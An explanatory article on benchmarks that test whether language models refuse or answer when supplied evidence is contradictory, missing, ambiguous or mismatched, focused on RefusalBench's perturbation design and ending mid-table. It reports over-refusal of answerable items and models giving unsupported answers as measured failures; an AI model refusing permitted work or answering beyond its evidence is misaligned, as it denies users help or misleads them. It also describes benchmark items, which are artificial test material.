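# How language models handle flawed or uncertain evidence, and how perturbation tests probe their refusals

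## Refusing because the evidence is not good enough

Many question-answering systems place a few passages from documents in a language model's input, next to the user's question, and instruct the model to answer from them. When the passages do not support any answer because they are incomplete, ambiguous, wrong or in conflict, the model should decline or qualify its answer. To test whether it does, a perturbation test starts with a question that the model can answer. The tester damages the evidence or the question in one known way and compares the responses.

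Suppose a model is asked "What was Harlow's revenue in 2023?" about an invented company, Harlow Tools, and is given this passage: "Page 4 of the annual report puts 2023 revenue at $10 million. The summary table on page 31 gives the same figure." The answer is $10 million. If the second sentence is changed to "The summary table on page 31 gives $12 million," the passage is still on topic and still contains revenue figures, but it no longer settles the question. A careful reader would decline to name one figure, or would report both and point out the conflict. A model that replies "$10 million" has picked one of the two figures without any justification from the passage.

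*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) uses the same two figures as its example of contradictory evidence. It defines selective refusal as the ability to refuse when the evidence requires it and to answer when it does not.

The passages in a model's input are called its context, or evidence. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component finds the passages and a language model uses them to write the answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which describes a system that searched 21 million hundred-word chunks of Wikipedia. The paper contrasts this searchable store with the model's parametric knowledge, which the model learned in training and can state without any passage.

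The two sources of knowledge mix, and you can't tell from the answer alone which one produced it. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries, the system of Lewis and colleagues correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved document contained the answer. A system that could only copy text from the documents would have scored zero on these. Lewis and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it is one for someone who just wants the answer. But it complicates refusal, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the evidence supported it. If Harlow were a famous company, a model might remember its true revenue and answer correctly even though the passage it was given contradicts itself.

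### What the user can see

A user who sees the answer "$10 million" can't tell from the answer alone whether the passage supported it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of studies on how people catch AI errors, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) point out that right and wrong responses can be equally fluent, confident and coherent. Users become suspicious mainly when something in the response makes a possible error visible, such as an inconsistency or a source they can check. General warnings that the system can make mistakes are easy to add but had the weakest and most mixed effects in the studies reviewed.

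In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) asked crowd workers to compare two RAG responses to the same query. One drew on relevant passages with good coverage, and the other drew on partly relevant passages or on parametric knowledge alone. Workers found the better response more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons. When the researchers added truthful notes on each response's sources or omissions, the number rose to 165, leaving 135 comparisons in which workers did not find the better response more trustworthy. Only 21 people took part, and they could also rate the two responses equal, so they did not necessarily prefer the worse response in the remaining comparisons.

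The kind of help people get also affects how well they check AI-generated answers. In the user study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers that contained known errors. Those who saw retrieved passages did as well as those given the full document, and worked faster. Participants who saw a language model's explanation of whether the claim was supported were also quick, but they relied on it too much and were less accurate.

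Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that people learn which assistants to trust if they are told the right answer after each conversation. With that feedback, participants went along with a consistently accurate assistant 67% of the time and a consistently inaccurate one 21% of the time. Without it, the accurate assistant persuaded them 38% of the time and the inaccurate one 48%. These assistants had instructions to argue for a position, which is a harsher situation than a model working from a bad passage. But the missing feedback is realistic, because someone who asks about Harlow's revenue will often never learn that the answer was unsupported.

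The organisation that runs a system may be held responsible for its errors. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which Blanchard and colleagues describe, a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Refusal over evidence and refusal over safety

Most people who have seen a chatbot refuse have seen a safety refusal, where the model declines because the request is harmful or against policy. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of abstention, or refusing to answer, identifies three grounds for it: the query and its context may not permit an answer, the model may not know enough, or answering may conflict with human values. In its framework, a system should abstain fully if any one of the three requires it.

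Muhamed and colleagues distinguish epistemic refusal, which responds to unreliable information, from compliance refusal, which follows a policy. A rough way to tell them apart is to ask what would remove the reason for refusing. If Harlow corrects its summary table, the model should answer, whereas no correction to a document makes a harmful request acceptable. The two kinds of refusal may be less distinct inside the models. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) found signs that small models have an internal component common to refusals over ambiguity, missing knowledge and safety.

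Two unrelated benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) are named RefusalBench. Muhamed and colleagues presented the first, which tests how models handle flawed evidence, at a European computational linguistics conference in March 2026. The second, by Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), tests safety refusals with 141 prompts about protein design, in 47 groups of three. The prompts in each group share the same task but have different target proteins, ranging from a harmless human protein to a toxin or a protein from a dangerous organism. In May 2026 they found that refusal rates across 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%. These rates do not measure whether a model would notice two conflicting revenue figures. Below, RefusalBench refers to the test of flawed evidence.

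### Responses and outcomes

A model can do more than answer or refuse. Of the six replies below, three fit the damaged Harlow passage and the original question, and the other three need a slightly different question or passage.

| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer | "$10 million." |
| Hedge | "Probably $10 million, though the report is inconsistent." |
| Partial answer | Asked for revenue and headcount: "Harlow had 80 employees. The revenue figures conflict." |
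| Correction of the question | Asked about the revenue of Harlow's Mars division: "The report lists no such division." |
| Request for clarification | When the report covers both a calendar year and a financial year: "Which one do you mean?" |
| Refusal | "The report gives two different figures, so it does not establish the revenue." |

Researchers disagree about which responses count as refusing. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly as any response that refrains from answering directly, including one with caveats or a partial answer. In its opening example, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give when the prescription is 5 mg per kilogram. The dose depends on the dog's weight, which the owner hasn't given. The useful reply is to ask for the weight, and this counts as abstention.

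Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a scale from 0 (the model simply answers) to 1 (it abstains fully), with replies such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." in between. They exclude replies that ignore or reframe the question, which they regard as failures to follow instructions. Under this broad definition, a cautious reply that mentions both of Harlow's figures would count as abstention, but RefusalBench's instructions require the model either to answer outright or to give a code that names its reason for refusing.

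Once a test has sorted every reply into answer or refusal, there are four basic outcomes.

| | The model answers | The model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence supports an answer | Correct answer, if the content is right | False refusal |
| The evidence does not support an answer | Missed refusal | Correct refusal |

A wrong answer to an answerable question is an ordinary error and falls outside the four categories. A missed refusal still counts as one when the answer happens to be true. If Harlow did earn $10 million, a model that gave this figure from the contradictory passage was right by luck. Measuring only one kind of refusal error is not very informative, since a model that refuses everything never misses a refusal.

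### From SQuAD 2.0 to altered evidence

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a reading test in which a system finds the answer to a question in a Wikipedia paragraph. In its first version, every question had an answer in the paragraph, so a system could do well by choosing the text that looked most related to the question, without checking that it was an answer. To prevent this, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which added 53,775 unanswerable questions about the same paragraphs.

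Crowd workers were asked to make each new question relevant to the paragraph and to make sure the paragraph contained a tempting wrong answer of the right type. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting, without naming it, and then the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. The question asks for the treaty's name, and a system that only looks for the name of a nearby law will return the Bald Eagle Protection Act. About half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both people and machines, exactly matched the tempting answer.

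The best system they tested scored 85.8 on the old version and 66.3 on the new one, where humans scored 89.5. These are F1 scores, which give credit for partial overlap with the correct answer. A system that always abstained would have scored 48.9 on the new version, because 4,332 of the 8,862 test questions had no answer. The best system was closer to that baseline than to human performance. These 2018 systems are long obsolete, but the baseline still shows how high a system can score by refusing every question when many are unanswerable.

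SQuAD 2.0 distinguished only between questions with and without an answer. *Question Answering for Privacy Policies* (2019) pointed out that this groups together unanswerable questions that may need different treatment. For that paper, legal experts sorted 573 unanswerable questions by cause. Some were too vague, but many were clear questions that a privacy policy could reasonably have addressed but didn't. Later datasets often covered a single cause. Muhamed and colleagues list AmbigQA (2020) for ambiguous questions and FalseQA (2023) for questions with a false assumption, among others. AbstentionBench then combined 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, into a single test.

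This earlier work widened the range of unanswerable questions. RefusalBench instead starts with questions that have good answers, then uses written instructions to add flaws of a specified type and severity to the question or its context.

### What a matched pair shows

This should be better than collecting more unanswerable questions because the answerable and unanswerable items differ in ways other than answerability.

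The SelfAware dataset, from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023), has 1,032 unanswerable questions from sites such as Quora and HowStuffWorks, and 2,337 answerable ones from three existing question-answering datasets. The answerable questions were chosen to be close in meaning to the unanswerable ones, but the different sources make refusal rates hard to interpret. If a model refuses the unanswerable questions more often, the rates alone can't show whether it recognised that they have no answer or reacted to the style of questions on a web forum.

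This worry is plausible. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, describe a well-known dataset that tests whether a model can judge if one sentence follows from another. The words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never appear in examples where it does follow, so a model can gain points from the words alone. To address this, they had experts make small edits that change the correct label but leave the rest of the example, including accidental cues, unchanged. A model counts as consistent only if it gets every version right. Across ten datasets, performance fell by as much as 25% on the edited items.

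There are several ways to pair answerable and unanswerable questions to test refusal. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses 800 pairs from SQuAD 2.0, each with one answerable and one unanswerable question about the same paragraph. This keeps the passage's topic and style fixed, but the questions differ, so a model might react to their wording. *DeclineCraft* (2026), a RAG benchmark, addresses this problem by comparing three models as question writers and using the one whose answerable and unanswerable questions were hardest to tell apart by wording alone.

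Changing the evidence and leaving the question alone removes the difficulty. In the Harlow case the question is identical, word for word, before and after. If a model reliably answers from the first passage and refuses on the second, the question can't be the cause, because only one sentence of evidence has changed. A model that always answers fails on the damaged version, and a model that always refuses fails on the original. Muhamed and colleagues add a further safeguard in the part of RefusalBench that uses Natural Questions. They kept only base questions that all the leading models in their study answered correctly from the undamaged passage, so that a later failure points to the damage and not to a hard question. (Some of their perturbations alter the question instead. Those pairs isolate the effect of the edit, but not of the evidence alone.)

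The pair is harder to interpret when behaviour does not change. In *Load-Bearing Context*, Majmudar and Filatova (2026) deleted one example at a time from 53 United Kingdom Linguistics Olympiad puzzles, in which the solver works out the rules of a language from a few translated examples. In a Pali puzzle, for instance, only one example contains the word *hoti* ("is"), and two of the questions need it. By their count, 46 of the puzzles had at least one example whose deletion left a question without the words it needed.

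Three leading models were explicitly told to abstain if the information was insufficient. They rarely did, and they often still answered correctly. They may have known the language or remembered the published puzzle. Or they may have worked out the missing word from related forms, in which case the question was still answerable and refusing would have been a mistake. Majmudar and Filatova treat each word between spaces as one indivisible unit, and they accept that this cannot prove a puzzle unsolvable. Their pairs show that the deletion made little difference to the models' willingness to answer, but not why.

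Gardner and colleagues note that tests using their edited examples can reveal that a model lacks an ability but can't confirm that the model has it, since nobody can write every possible edit. The same limit applies when a model refuses on the damaged Harlow passage. It has caught one contradiction between two round figures in neighbouring sentences, but it might still miss the same contradiction if the figures were ten pages apart.

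## Kinds of flaw in evidence, and how severe each is

The damaged Harlow passage gives two revenue figures that can't both be right. Evidence can be flawed in other ways, and the most useful reply depends on the kind of flaw. If the passage leaves out the figure, the user needs to look elsewhere, but if the question rests on a mistake, the user needs to know about it.

RefusalBench sorts flaws into six categories with three intensities each, which makes 18 combinations. For each combination, Muhamed and colleagues prepared about ten levers, which are specific written instructions for changing a question or its context. There are 176 levers in total.

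### The six categories

A question or passage is ambiguous when it has several plausible readings and nothing settles which is right. One lever, "Dual-eligible Pronoun", introduces two people of the same gender and then a pronoun that could refer to either. In the catalogue's example, a senator phones a governor "before she entered the chamber", and the question is who entered.

Contradiction means that the passage contains claims that can't all be true. With the lever "Dual-authoritative Dates", two credible sources give different dates for the same event. For example, an archive gives 1918 as the year a treaty was signed, and a history book gives 1919. This flaw always goes into the context.

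To create missing information, the tester also edits the context, removing a fact that the answer depends on. For instance, "Price Redacted" replaces a sum of money with "an undisclosed amount", so the reader still learns that a company bought something but not what it paid.

A false premise is a flaw in the question, which assumes something the passage contradicts. In the example for "Stopped vs. Never Started", the question asks why John stopped attending meetings, but the passage says he has never attended any. No further document would help, because there is no reason to find.

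In a granularity mismatch, the passage has relevant information at the wrong level of detail. In "Long-range Trend Extrapolation", the passage gives a company's sales for 2021 and 2022, and the question asks about its growth over the past decade. Neither the passage nor the question is flawed on its own, so Muhamed and colleagues place the flaw in the relation between them.

They do the same with epistemic mismatch, where the question asks for an opinion, a prediction or a moral judgement but the passage contains only facts. In the lever "Next-quarter Sales Prediction", the passage gives last quarter's sales and the question asks for next quarter's.

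The location of a flaw affects who could repair it. Harlow can correct a contradictory report or publish a missing figure, but only the user can withdraw a false premise. With a granularity mismatch, the user could ask about only the two years the passage covers, or someone could find data for the other eight. The location also affects how much a matched pair shows. Only contradiction and missing information always leave the question's wording unchanged, so these two categories give the cleanest comparison between good and damaged evidence.

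### When two categories fit

Suppose a user asks for the revenue of Harlow's Mars division, and the passage says that Harlow has no such division. The revenue figure is missing because the division doesn't exist, and a reply that mentions only the missing figure might lead the user to search for it.

RefusalBench requires a single reason for each refusal, so it needs a rule for cases like this. The instructions tell the model to go down a fixed list and give the first reason that applies:

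1. False premise
2. Ambiguity
3. Granularity mismatch
4. Contradiction
5. Epistemic mismatch
6. Missing information

The Mars question therefore counts as a false premise. According to the instructions, the order is meant to pick out the most specific reason. This explains why missing information comes last. Almost any question that a passage can't answer involves missing information, so if that category came first, it would take in most of the questions that belong in the other categories.

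The distinction between missing information and granularity mismatch is especially fine. Under the instructions, missing information covers only facts that are entirely absent, while granularity mismatch covers information that is present at the wrong scale. If the Harlow passage gives revenue for January to March and the question asks about the whole year, the right code is granularity mismatch. But if a model said "the passage doesn't give revenue for the full year", that would be true, and the user would know exactly what to look for.

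Specificity doesn't explain the rest of the order so well. Take a report that gives $10 million in one place and $12 million in another, where one figure might refer to the calendar year and the other to the financial year. You could call this a contradiction or an ambiguity, and neither is obviously more specific. Under the rule it is an ambiguity. The catalogue also has a question about whether a sorting algorithm is morally good, accompanied only by a piece of code. This looks like a request for a moral judgement, but it appears under granularity mismatch, which is higher on the list. (Some other labels in the catalogue are open to dispute even with the rule.)

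I'd treat the order as a labelling convention, then, and not as a discovery about how evidence fails.

RefusalBench counts a refusal as correct only if the model gives the expected reason. A model that reported a conflict between $10 million and $12 million could therefore lose the point, even though its answer would have served the user well.

### Three intensities

Each category has three intensities. At low intensity, the change introduces a slight uncertainty that a competent model should be able to resolve, so the model should answer. At medium intensity the defect is clear, and at high intensity it is severe, often a logical paradox. The model should refuse in both cases.

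The low-intensity items test for over-caution. They have a small visible flaw, so a model that refuses whenever something looks odd will refuse them. They are also the only answerable items in RefusalBench, because every item in the finished benchmark is perturbed. The false refusal rate therefore measures how often a model refuses slightly damaged evidence, and is a poor guide to how often it would refuse a clean passage.

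The table below applies all 18 combinations to the undamaged Harlow item, in which pages 4 and 31 both give $10 million. The examples are invented, but most follow levers in the catalogue.

| Category | Low: answer | Medium: refuse | High: refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks for Harlow's "turnover". The passage mentions only sales turnover, of $10 million. | The question asks for Harlow's "turnover". The passage gives sales turnover of $10 million and staff turnover of 12%. | The passage covers two unrelated companies called Harlow, with revenues of $10 million and $45 million. |
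| Contradiction | Page 31 gives $9.98 million. | Page 31 gives $12 million. | Page 31 gives $1 billion. |
| Missing information | The passage no longer has the page numbers, but still gives $10 million. | Both pages describe the revenue as "undisclosed". | A passage about a football club replaces the whole report. |
| False premise | "What was the 2023 revenue of Harlow, the Marlow subsidiary?" The passage doesn't mention Marlow. | "Why does page 31 give a lower figure than page 4?" | "What colour was Harlow's 2023 revenue?" |
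| Granularity mismatch | The passage gives four quarterly figures and their total, $10 million. | The passage gives revenue for January to March only. | "What was the total revenue of all the world's toolmakers?" |
| Epistemic mismatch | "Was Harlow's 2023 revenue above $8 million?" | "What will Harlow's revenue be next year?" | "What would Harlow have earned if nobody had invented electricity?" |

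A choice between answering and refusing leaves out the best reply to the Marlow question, which is probably "$10 million, though the passage doesn't say that Harlow belongs to Marlow." RefusalBench treats answering as correct here and has no separate category for a reply that includes the correction.

### What other schemes include

AbstentionBench also has six categories, which it calls scenarios. Kirichenko and colleagues derived them by looking through existing datasets for situations that called for abstention, whereas Muhamed and colleagues needed categories that a writer could use as instructions for damaging an item.

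Three of their scenarios closely resemble categories in RefusalBench. False premise is the same idea in both. Subjective questions, whose answers depend on personal viewpoint or experience, fall under epistemic mismatch. Underspecified context, which lacks a key detail, corresponds to missing information.

A fourth kind, underspecified intent, covers questions that don't make clear what the user wants. It overlaps with ambiguity but also includes questions that leave something out. RefusalBench removes information only from the context, so a dog owner's question about a dose that doesn't give the dog's weight doesn't clearly fit any of its categories. *InsufficiencyBench* (2026) studies this problem in legal advice, where people often omit facts that would change the outcome. It tests whether a model notices the gap, identifies what is missing and avoids a premature conclusion.

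The two remaining scenarios concern what is known outside the passage. "Answer unknown" covers questions with no documented, generally accepted answer. Kirichenko and colleagues separate these from underspecified context by whether more detail would help. More detail would make the dog owner's question about a dose answerable, but not an open scientific question. "Stale" covers questions about events after the model's training, for which its knowledge may be out of date.

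AbstentionBench, in turn, has no scenario for contradiction or granularity mismatch. It also doesn't rank its scenarios in order of precedence, although Kirichenko and colleagues say that the scenarios overlap and don't cover everything. It doesn't need to because its judge (the model that grades the responses) checks only whether a response abstains, not whether it gives the right reason.

CoCoNot, which Brahman and colleagues published in 2024, has a wider scope. Muhamed and colleagues describe its taxonomy as covering requests that a model shouldn't comply with, including unsafe, unsupported, indeterminate and incomprehensible ones. This is useful for studying when an assistant should refuse in general, but it mixes safety refusals with refusals over evidence. AbstentionBench uses only the parts of CoCoNot that suit its purpose.

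UAEval4RAG, by Peng and colleagues (2024), combines a taxonomy with a procedure for generating unanswerable questions about any collection of documents, so a company could use it on its own files. But because the method only generates questions and doesn't alter the documents, it can't show what happens when a contradiction is introduced into them, for example by changing a summary table.

### Evidence that is coherent, relevant and false

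Suppose that pages 4 and 31 both say $12 million, but Harlow actually earned $10 million. The passage is on topic and consistent, and it answers the question. None of RefusalBench's six categories applies. A model that replies "$12 million" has followed its instructions to answer only from the passages and ignore outside knowledge.

The closest lever is "Fringe vs. Official Source", in which official records give Paris as the capital of France and a blog claims that it is Lyon. The passage contains a false statement, but also a more credible source that contradicts it. Without the official records, the item would fall outside the scheme.

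Leaving such cases out is reasonable because nobody could find the error in the Harlow report by reading it more carefully. A model could flag the error only if it had learned the true figure in training or had some reason to treat the source as unreliable. But a model that readily rejects documents for conflicting with its training will also reject correct ones that are newer than its training data. So a test with false but coherent passages would instead measure how a model weighs a document against what it learned in training.

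Other tests of supplied evidence are designed similarly. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) treats the reference material as authoritative and doesn't test whether it is true. FaithEval, a 2024 benchmark that Mohammadi discusses, includes false passages, but it tests whether models stay faithful to the passage.

Because of this omission, a model could get every RefusalBench item right and still repeat prices from an outdated list. For an organisation whose documents are often out of date, such errors may be the more common problem.

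### Whether severity is one scale

The low, medium and high intensity levels combine at least two things: whether the passage still supports an answer, and how easy the flaw is to notice. By definition, a low-intensity flaw is "subtle" and leaves the item answerable, while a high-intensity flaw is severe and prevents an answer.

These don't have to go together, as four versions of the Harlow evidence show.

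| | Easy to notice | Easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| The answer survives | The annual report gives $10 million, and an anonymous blog claims $900 million. | Page 4 gives $10 million, and page 31 gives $9.98 million. |
| The answer doesn't survive | Page 4 gives $10 million, and page 31 gives $1 billion. | A footnote says that the $10 million covers only nine months. |

Some obvious flaws in the catalogue are low intensity. One question asks for the population of the Big Apple, "the capital of Brazil", while the passage says that the capital of Brazil is Brasília. Almost everyone would notice the mistake, but the passage still gives New York's population, so the expected response is to answer. The senator's ambiguous pronoun is much easier to miss, yet it makes the question unanswerable.

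The difference between medium and high intensity is harder to define, because both call for a refusal. In one medium-intensity example, the question is what colour "the seal" is, and the passage mentions a grey harbour seal and a red wax seal. In a high-intensity example, the question is how much "the bat" weighs, and the passage mentions a baseball bat and a flying one, which is nearly the same flaw. Likewise, "Who did Apex acquire?" is a medium-intensity item when the passage says that Apex acquired a fintech rival, and a high-intensity item when it says that Apex announced a strategic acquisition.

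In the contradiction category, high intensity sometimes reflects a third quantity, the size of the possible error. If the correct figure is $10 million, a model that picks $12 million is off by a fifth, while one that picks $1 billion is off by a factor of a hundred. The larger conflict is no more unanswerable than the smaller one, but it is easier to notice, and a wrong guess would do more damage.

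Muhamed and colleagues found that models refused more often as intensity rose, with an average jump of 47 percentage points between low and medium. They take the overall rise as confirmation that subtle flaws are the hardest to detect. But models are supposed to answer at low intensity, so a low refusal rate there could mean either that a model overlooked the flaw or that it correctly judged the flaw harmless. The jump shows that models respond to the change in what the evidence supports, but it doesn't isolate the effect of subtlety.

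The step from medium to high is a fairer comparison because the right response stays the same. On the multi-document version of RefusalBench, GPT-4o's refusal rate rose by only one point at this step. GPT-4o was already refusing most items and had little room to refuse more, so the small rise doesn't show that visibility is unimportant.

Results from building the test suggest that flaws are easier to see at higher intensity. Muhamed and colleagues had language models write the altered items and other models check them. Items written by DeepSeek-R1 passed 91.0% of the time at low intensity and 96.5% at high. The researchers explain that high-intensity items need obvious flaws, whereas low-intensity ones need subtle changes that keep the text plausible.

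Testing whether models miss subtle flaws would require comparing subtle and obvious flaws that are equally fatal, such as the footnote about nine months and the figure of $1 billion. Testing whether models overreact to obvious flaws would require comparing the blog's $900 million with the $9.98 million on page 31. RefusalBench's levers could supply many of these examples, but its three labels don't sort them this way.

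### Sufficient and insufficient context

A simpler approach is to ignore severity and ask only whether the evidence is enough. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context C as sufficient for a question Q if there is at least one answer A′ that is plausible given the information in C. A plausible answer is one that could answer the question, such as a location for a question about someone's birthplace. Context that is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory can count as insufficient.

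Joren and colleagues' definition requires only that the passage support some answer, whereas the more familiar entailment test checks whether it supports a known answer. A sufficient passage can therefore be wrong, as the Harlow report would be with $12 million on both pages. They chose this definition because a working system has no list of correct answers to consult, and because the reference answers in datasets contain errors.

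Their examples show when a passage contains enough information to answer a question. A passage saying that Bob's mother was born in New York doesn't establish where Bob was born, but it would if it added that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York. A passage saying that Ali lives in Paris isn't enough to name the country, since there is also a Paris in Texas. It would be enough if it added that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille at the weekend.

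Most of the worked table is easy to describe in these terms. The passages in the low column are sufficient, and most of the others are not. Ambiguous questions are the exception. Joren and colleagues give the example of asking which sport Mia plays when the passage describes two people called Mia, one who plays basketball and one who plays volleyball. They count the passage as sufficient because it tells the two apart and answers the question for each. By the same reasoning, the passages about the two companies called Harlow and about the grey seal and the red seal are sufficient, but in RefusalBench the correct response in these cases is to refuse.

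The more generous label seems better for the user. "The harbour seal is grey and the wax seal is red" is a complete and helpful reply, so the model doesn't need to refuse. RefusalBench's label makes sense mainly because its instructions allow only a definitive answer or a refusal code.

#### What the labels revealed

Joren and colleagues used a language model to label items in bulk. They first labelled 115 difficult items by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one example, matched their labels on 93%. Checking only whether the reference answer appeared in the passage matched on about 81%. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) has since examined the limits of asking a model directly whether the context is sufficient.

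They then applied the labels to three question-answering datasets. One was MuSiQue, whose questions require combining two to four facts. The sampled items all came from the subset marked as answerable, but 55.4% of them had insufficient context. An "answerable" label is evidently not a reliable sign that the passages support an answer, so a tester who wants good base items has to check them.

The larger models in the study, all from 2024, usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models often made errors or abstained even with sufficient context.

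Models also abstained less often when given passages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since passages make more questions answerable, but Joren and colleagues suggest that the mere presence of context may also make models more confident.

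Models correctly answered between 35% and 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the passage supplied part of the answer and the model supplied the rest. For example, one question asks who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The passage says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series. Joren and colleagues think that knowledge from training explains most of the correct answers, but many remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without any passages.

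These answers may be successes or failures, depending on what the system is for. Joren and colleagues want a model to answer if the passage and the model's own knowledge are together sufficient. RefusalBench forbids outside knowledge, so an answer that depends on such knowledge is a missed refusal. Joren and colleagues' standard suits a general assistant, while RefusalBench's suits a system whose users need to trace every statement to a document.

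A system that refused whenever the context was labelled insufficient would also lose the correct answers that models give in those cases. Joren and colleagues combined the label with the model's confidence in its own answer, and had the system abstain when the combined score fell below a threshold. Among the questions the models answered, the share of correct answers was up to 10% higher than with confidence alone, though adding the label made no difference for the model Gemma 27B on MuSiQue. An operator can set the threshold high for medical questions and lower for creative work.

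#### More than two levels

A yes-or-no label still needs a cutoff, and the example of Ali shows that the cutoff is below certainty. The train to Marseille makes it almost certain that Ali lives in France, which is enough. Weaker clues would make it only likely. Joren and colleagues suggest replacing the binary label with a score in future work.

Zhang and Wu's Evidence Sufficiency Benchmark (*Computers, Materials & Continua*, 2026) has five levels. Mohammadi reports that these include partial support from which a reader can still infer an answer, and that models answered too readily when the evidence conflicted.

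Partial support is another useful category. Suppose the Harlow passage gives no revenue figure, but says that the company sold a million drills in 2023 at $10 each and sells little else. "About $10 million, judging by drill sales" is a better answer than a flat "$10 million", which overstates what the passage shows, or a refusal, which leaves the evidence unused.

Conflict is harder to place on a scale of sufficiency. More sales figures would strengthen the estimate from the drills, whereas a passage that gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million already has plenty of evidence. It lacks a reason to prefer one figure to the other.

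## Building a test by altering good evidence

To build RefusalBench, Muhamed and colleagues took 200 questions with good answers and had language models damage them according to written instructions. Half of the questions came with a single Wikipedia passage and produced the 1,600 items in RefusalBench-NQ. The other half came with ten passages from web documents and produced the 1,506 items in RefusalBench-GaRAGe. Making both sets and running more than 30 models on them cost less than $10,000 in computing.

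Each damaged item needs exactly one known flaw. If the Harlow passage accidentally has a second flaw, or still supports the answer after the change, the item's label is wrong and a model that behaves sensibly loses the point. Most of the steps below are meant to prevent this.

### Choosing questions that models can already answer

Muhamed and colleagues took the questions for the single-passage set from Natural Questions. To avoid hard questions, they kept only those whose passage contained an official short answer and that all the leading models in the study answered correctly. They then drew 100 of these at random.

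The filter checks the answer but not how the model reached it, so a model could pass by remembering a fact that the passage doesn't establish. Muhamed and colleagues illustrate their method with a question about when the East India Company took control of India. The expected answer is 1611, but the passage, as printed, says only that the company "gained a foothold in India in 1611". A foothold isn't control, so a careful reader might refuse to answer even before anyone has altered the item.

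The filter also depends on the models in the study. Anyone who tests a newer model should first run it on the 100 undamaged items, because it may not answer them all correctly.

The ten-passage set comes from GaRAGe, an existing benchmark for answering questions from many documents. Its filter was stricter: people had to have confirmed that each question was answerable, the answer had to be stable over time, and the question couldn't be too complex. Leading models also had to get a perfect score on a measure that requires the relevant passages to support every claim in the answer, so a remembered fact without that support would fail. Muhamed and colleagues then drew 20 questions from each of five fields: science, health, finance, business and industry, and law and government.

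### Mixing relevant and irrelevant passages

A search component usually returns some passages that are close to the topic but don't help. To imitate this, Muhamed and colleagues gave each question in the second set exactly ten passages. Up to five were relevant, starting with those the human-written reference answer cited. The rest were the irrelevant passages closest to the topic. Keeping the total at ten prevents differences in passage count from affecting the results.

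The extra passages make it harder to damage the evidence. If the Harlow report comes with a press release that also gives revenue of $10 million, the writer has to delete the figure from both. Creating a contradiction is easier because the writer only has to change one document, and adding a false premise is easier still because it goes into the question.

Muhamed and colleagues therefore gave the writers a different strategy for each category. For ambiguity, they told the writers to make several relevant passages or the question itself ambiguous, so that a reader could not avoid the problem by relying on a clearer passage.

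The irrelevant passages can also cause errors. Muhamed and colleagues report that a passage about a "charging foul" in sport could override a clear passage about credit charges. Some failures on this set may therefore come from distraction rather than the planted flaw. The perfect scores on the base questions don't fully rule this out, because the researchers describe cutting the context to ten passages as a later step.

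### Writing one change

The procedure fixes the category, the intensity and the part to alter before a model writes anything, which settles the expected response in advance.

The writer, a language model, receives the question, the evidence, the correct answer and a list of levers for that combination of category and intensity. It must apply exactly one lever and change nothing else. If it applied two, a tester couldn't tell which one the model under test had reacted to. The alteration must also match the intensity, which determines whether the altered evidence should still support the answer.

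Experts wrote the logical condition behind each of the 176 levers, and three models generated the examples. The researchers kept an example only when all three models agreed. A human expert then checked every lever and example.

Muhamed and colleagues describe the lever as a target set in advance, but their prompt lets the writer choose one from the list, and writers may prefer the easy ones. They later balanced the single-passage set by category and by writer, but they don't report how often each lever appears, so some of the 176 may be rare in the finished test.

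Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Nova Pro wrote drafts independently. With only one writer, a model under test might learn to react to that writer's style instead of the flaw. Even one draft per combination gives 7,200 drafts for each set (100 base items × 18 combinations × 4 writers).

### Two drafts of the Harlow contradiction

Suppose the writer must add a medium-intensity contradiction to the undamaged Harlow passage, in which pages 4 and 31 both give $10 million. It chooses the lever "Contradiction in Reported Speech", in which one source gives two versions of the same event or statement.

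Here are two invented drafts of the second sentence:

- **Draft A:** "The summary table on page 31 gives $12 million for the financial year ending in March 2024."
- **Draft B:** "The summary table on page 31 gives 2023 revenue as $12 million."

Draft A explains that the two figures cover different periods. This makes it read more naturally, because real reports tend to explain such differences, but it also removes the contradiction, so page 4 still answers the question. If the test included this item, it would mark down a model that correctly replied "$10 million" for failing to refuse.

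The verifier's prompt has eight checks, which would come out as follows.

| Check | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|
| Does the change follow the lever? | No, the statements are about different periods | Yes |
| Is the intensity right? | No, the flaw is harmless | Yes |
| Did the writer alter only the intended part? | Yes | Yes |
| Does the change create the intended kind of flaw? | No | Yes |
| Is the writing sound? | Yes | Yes |
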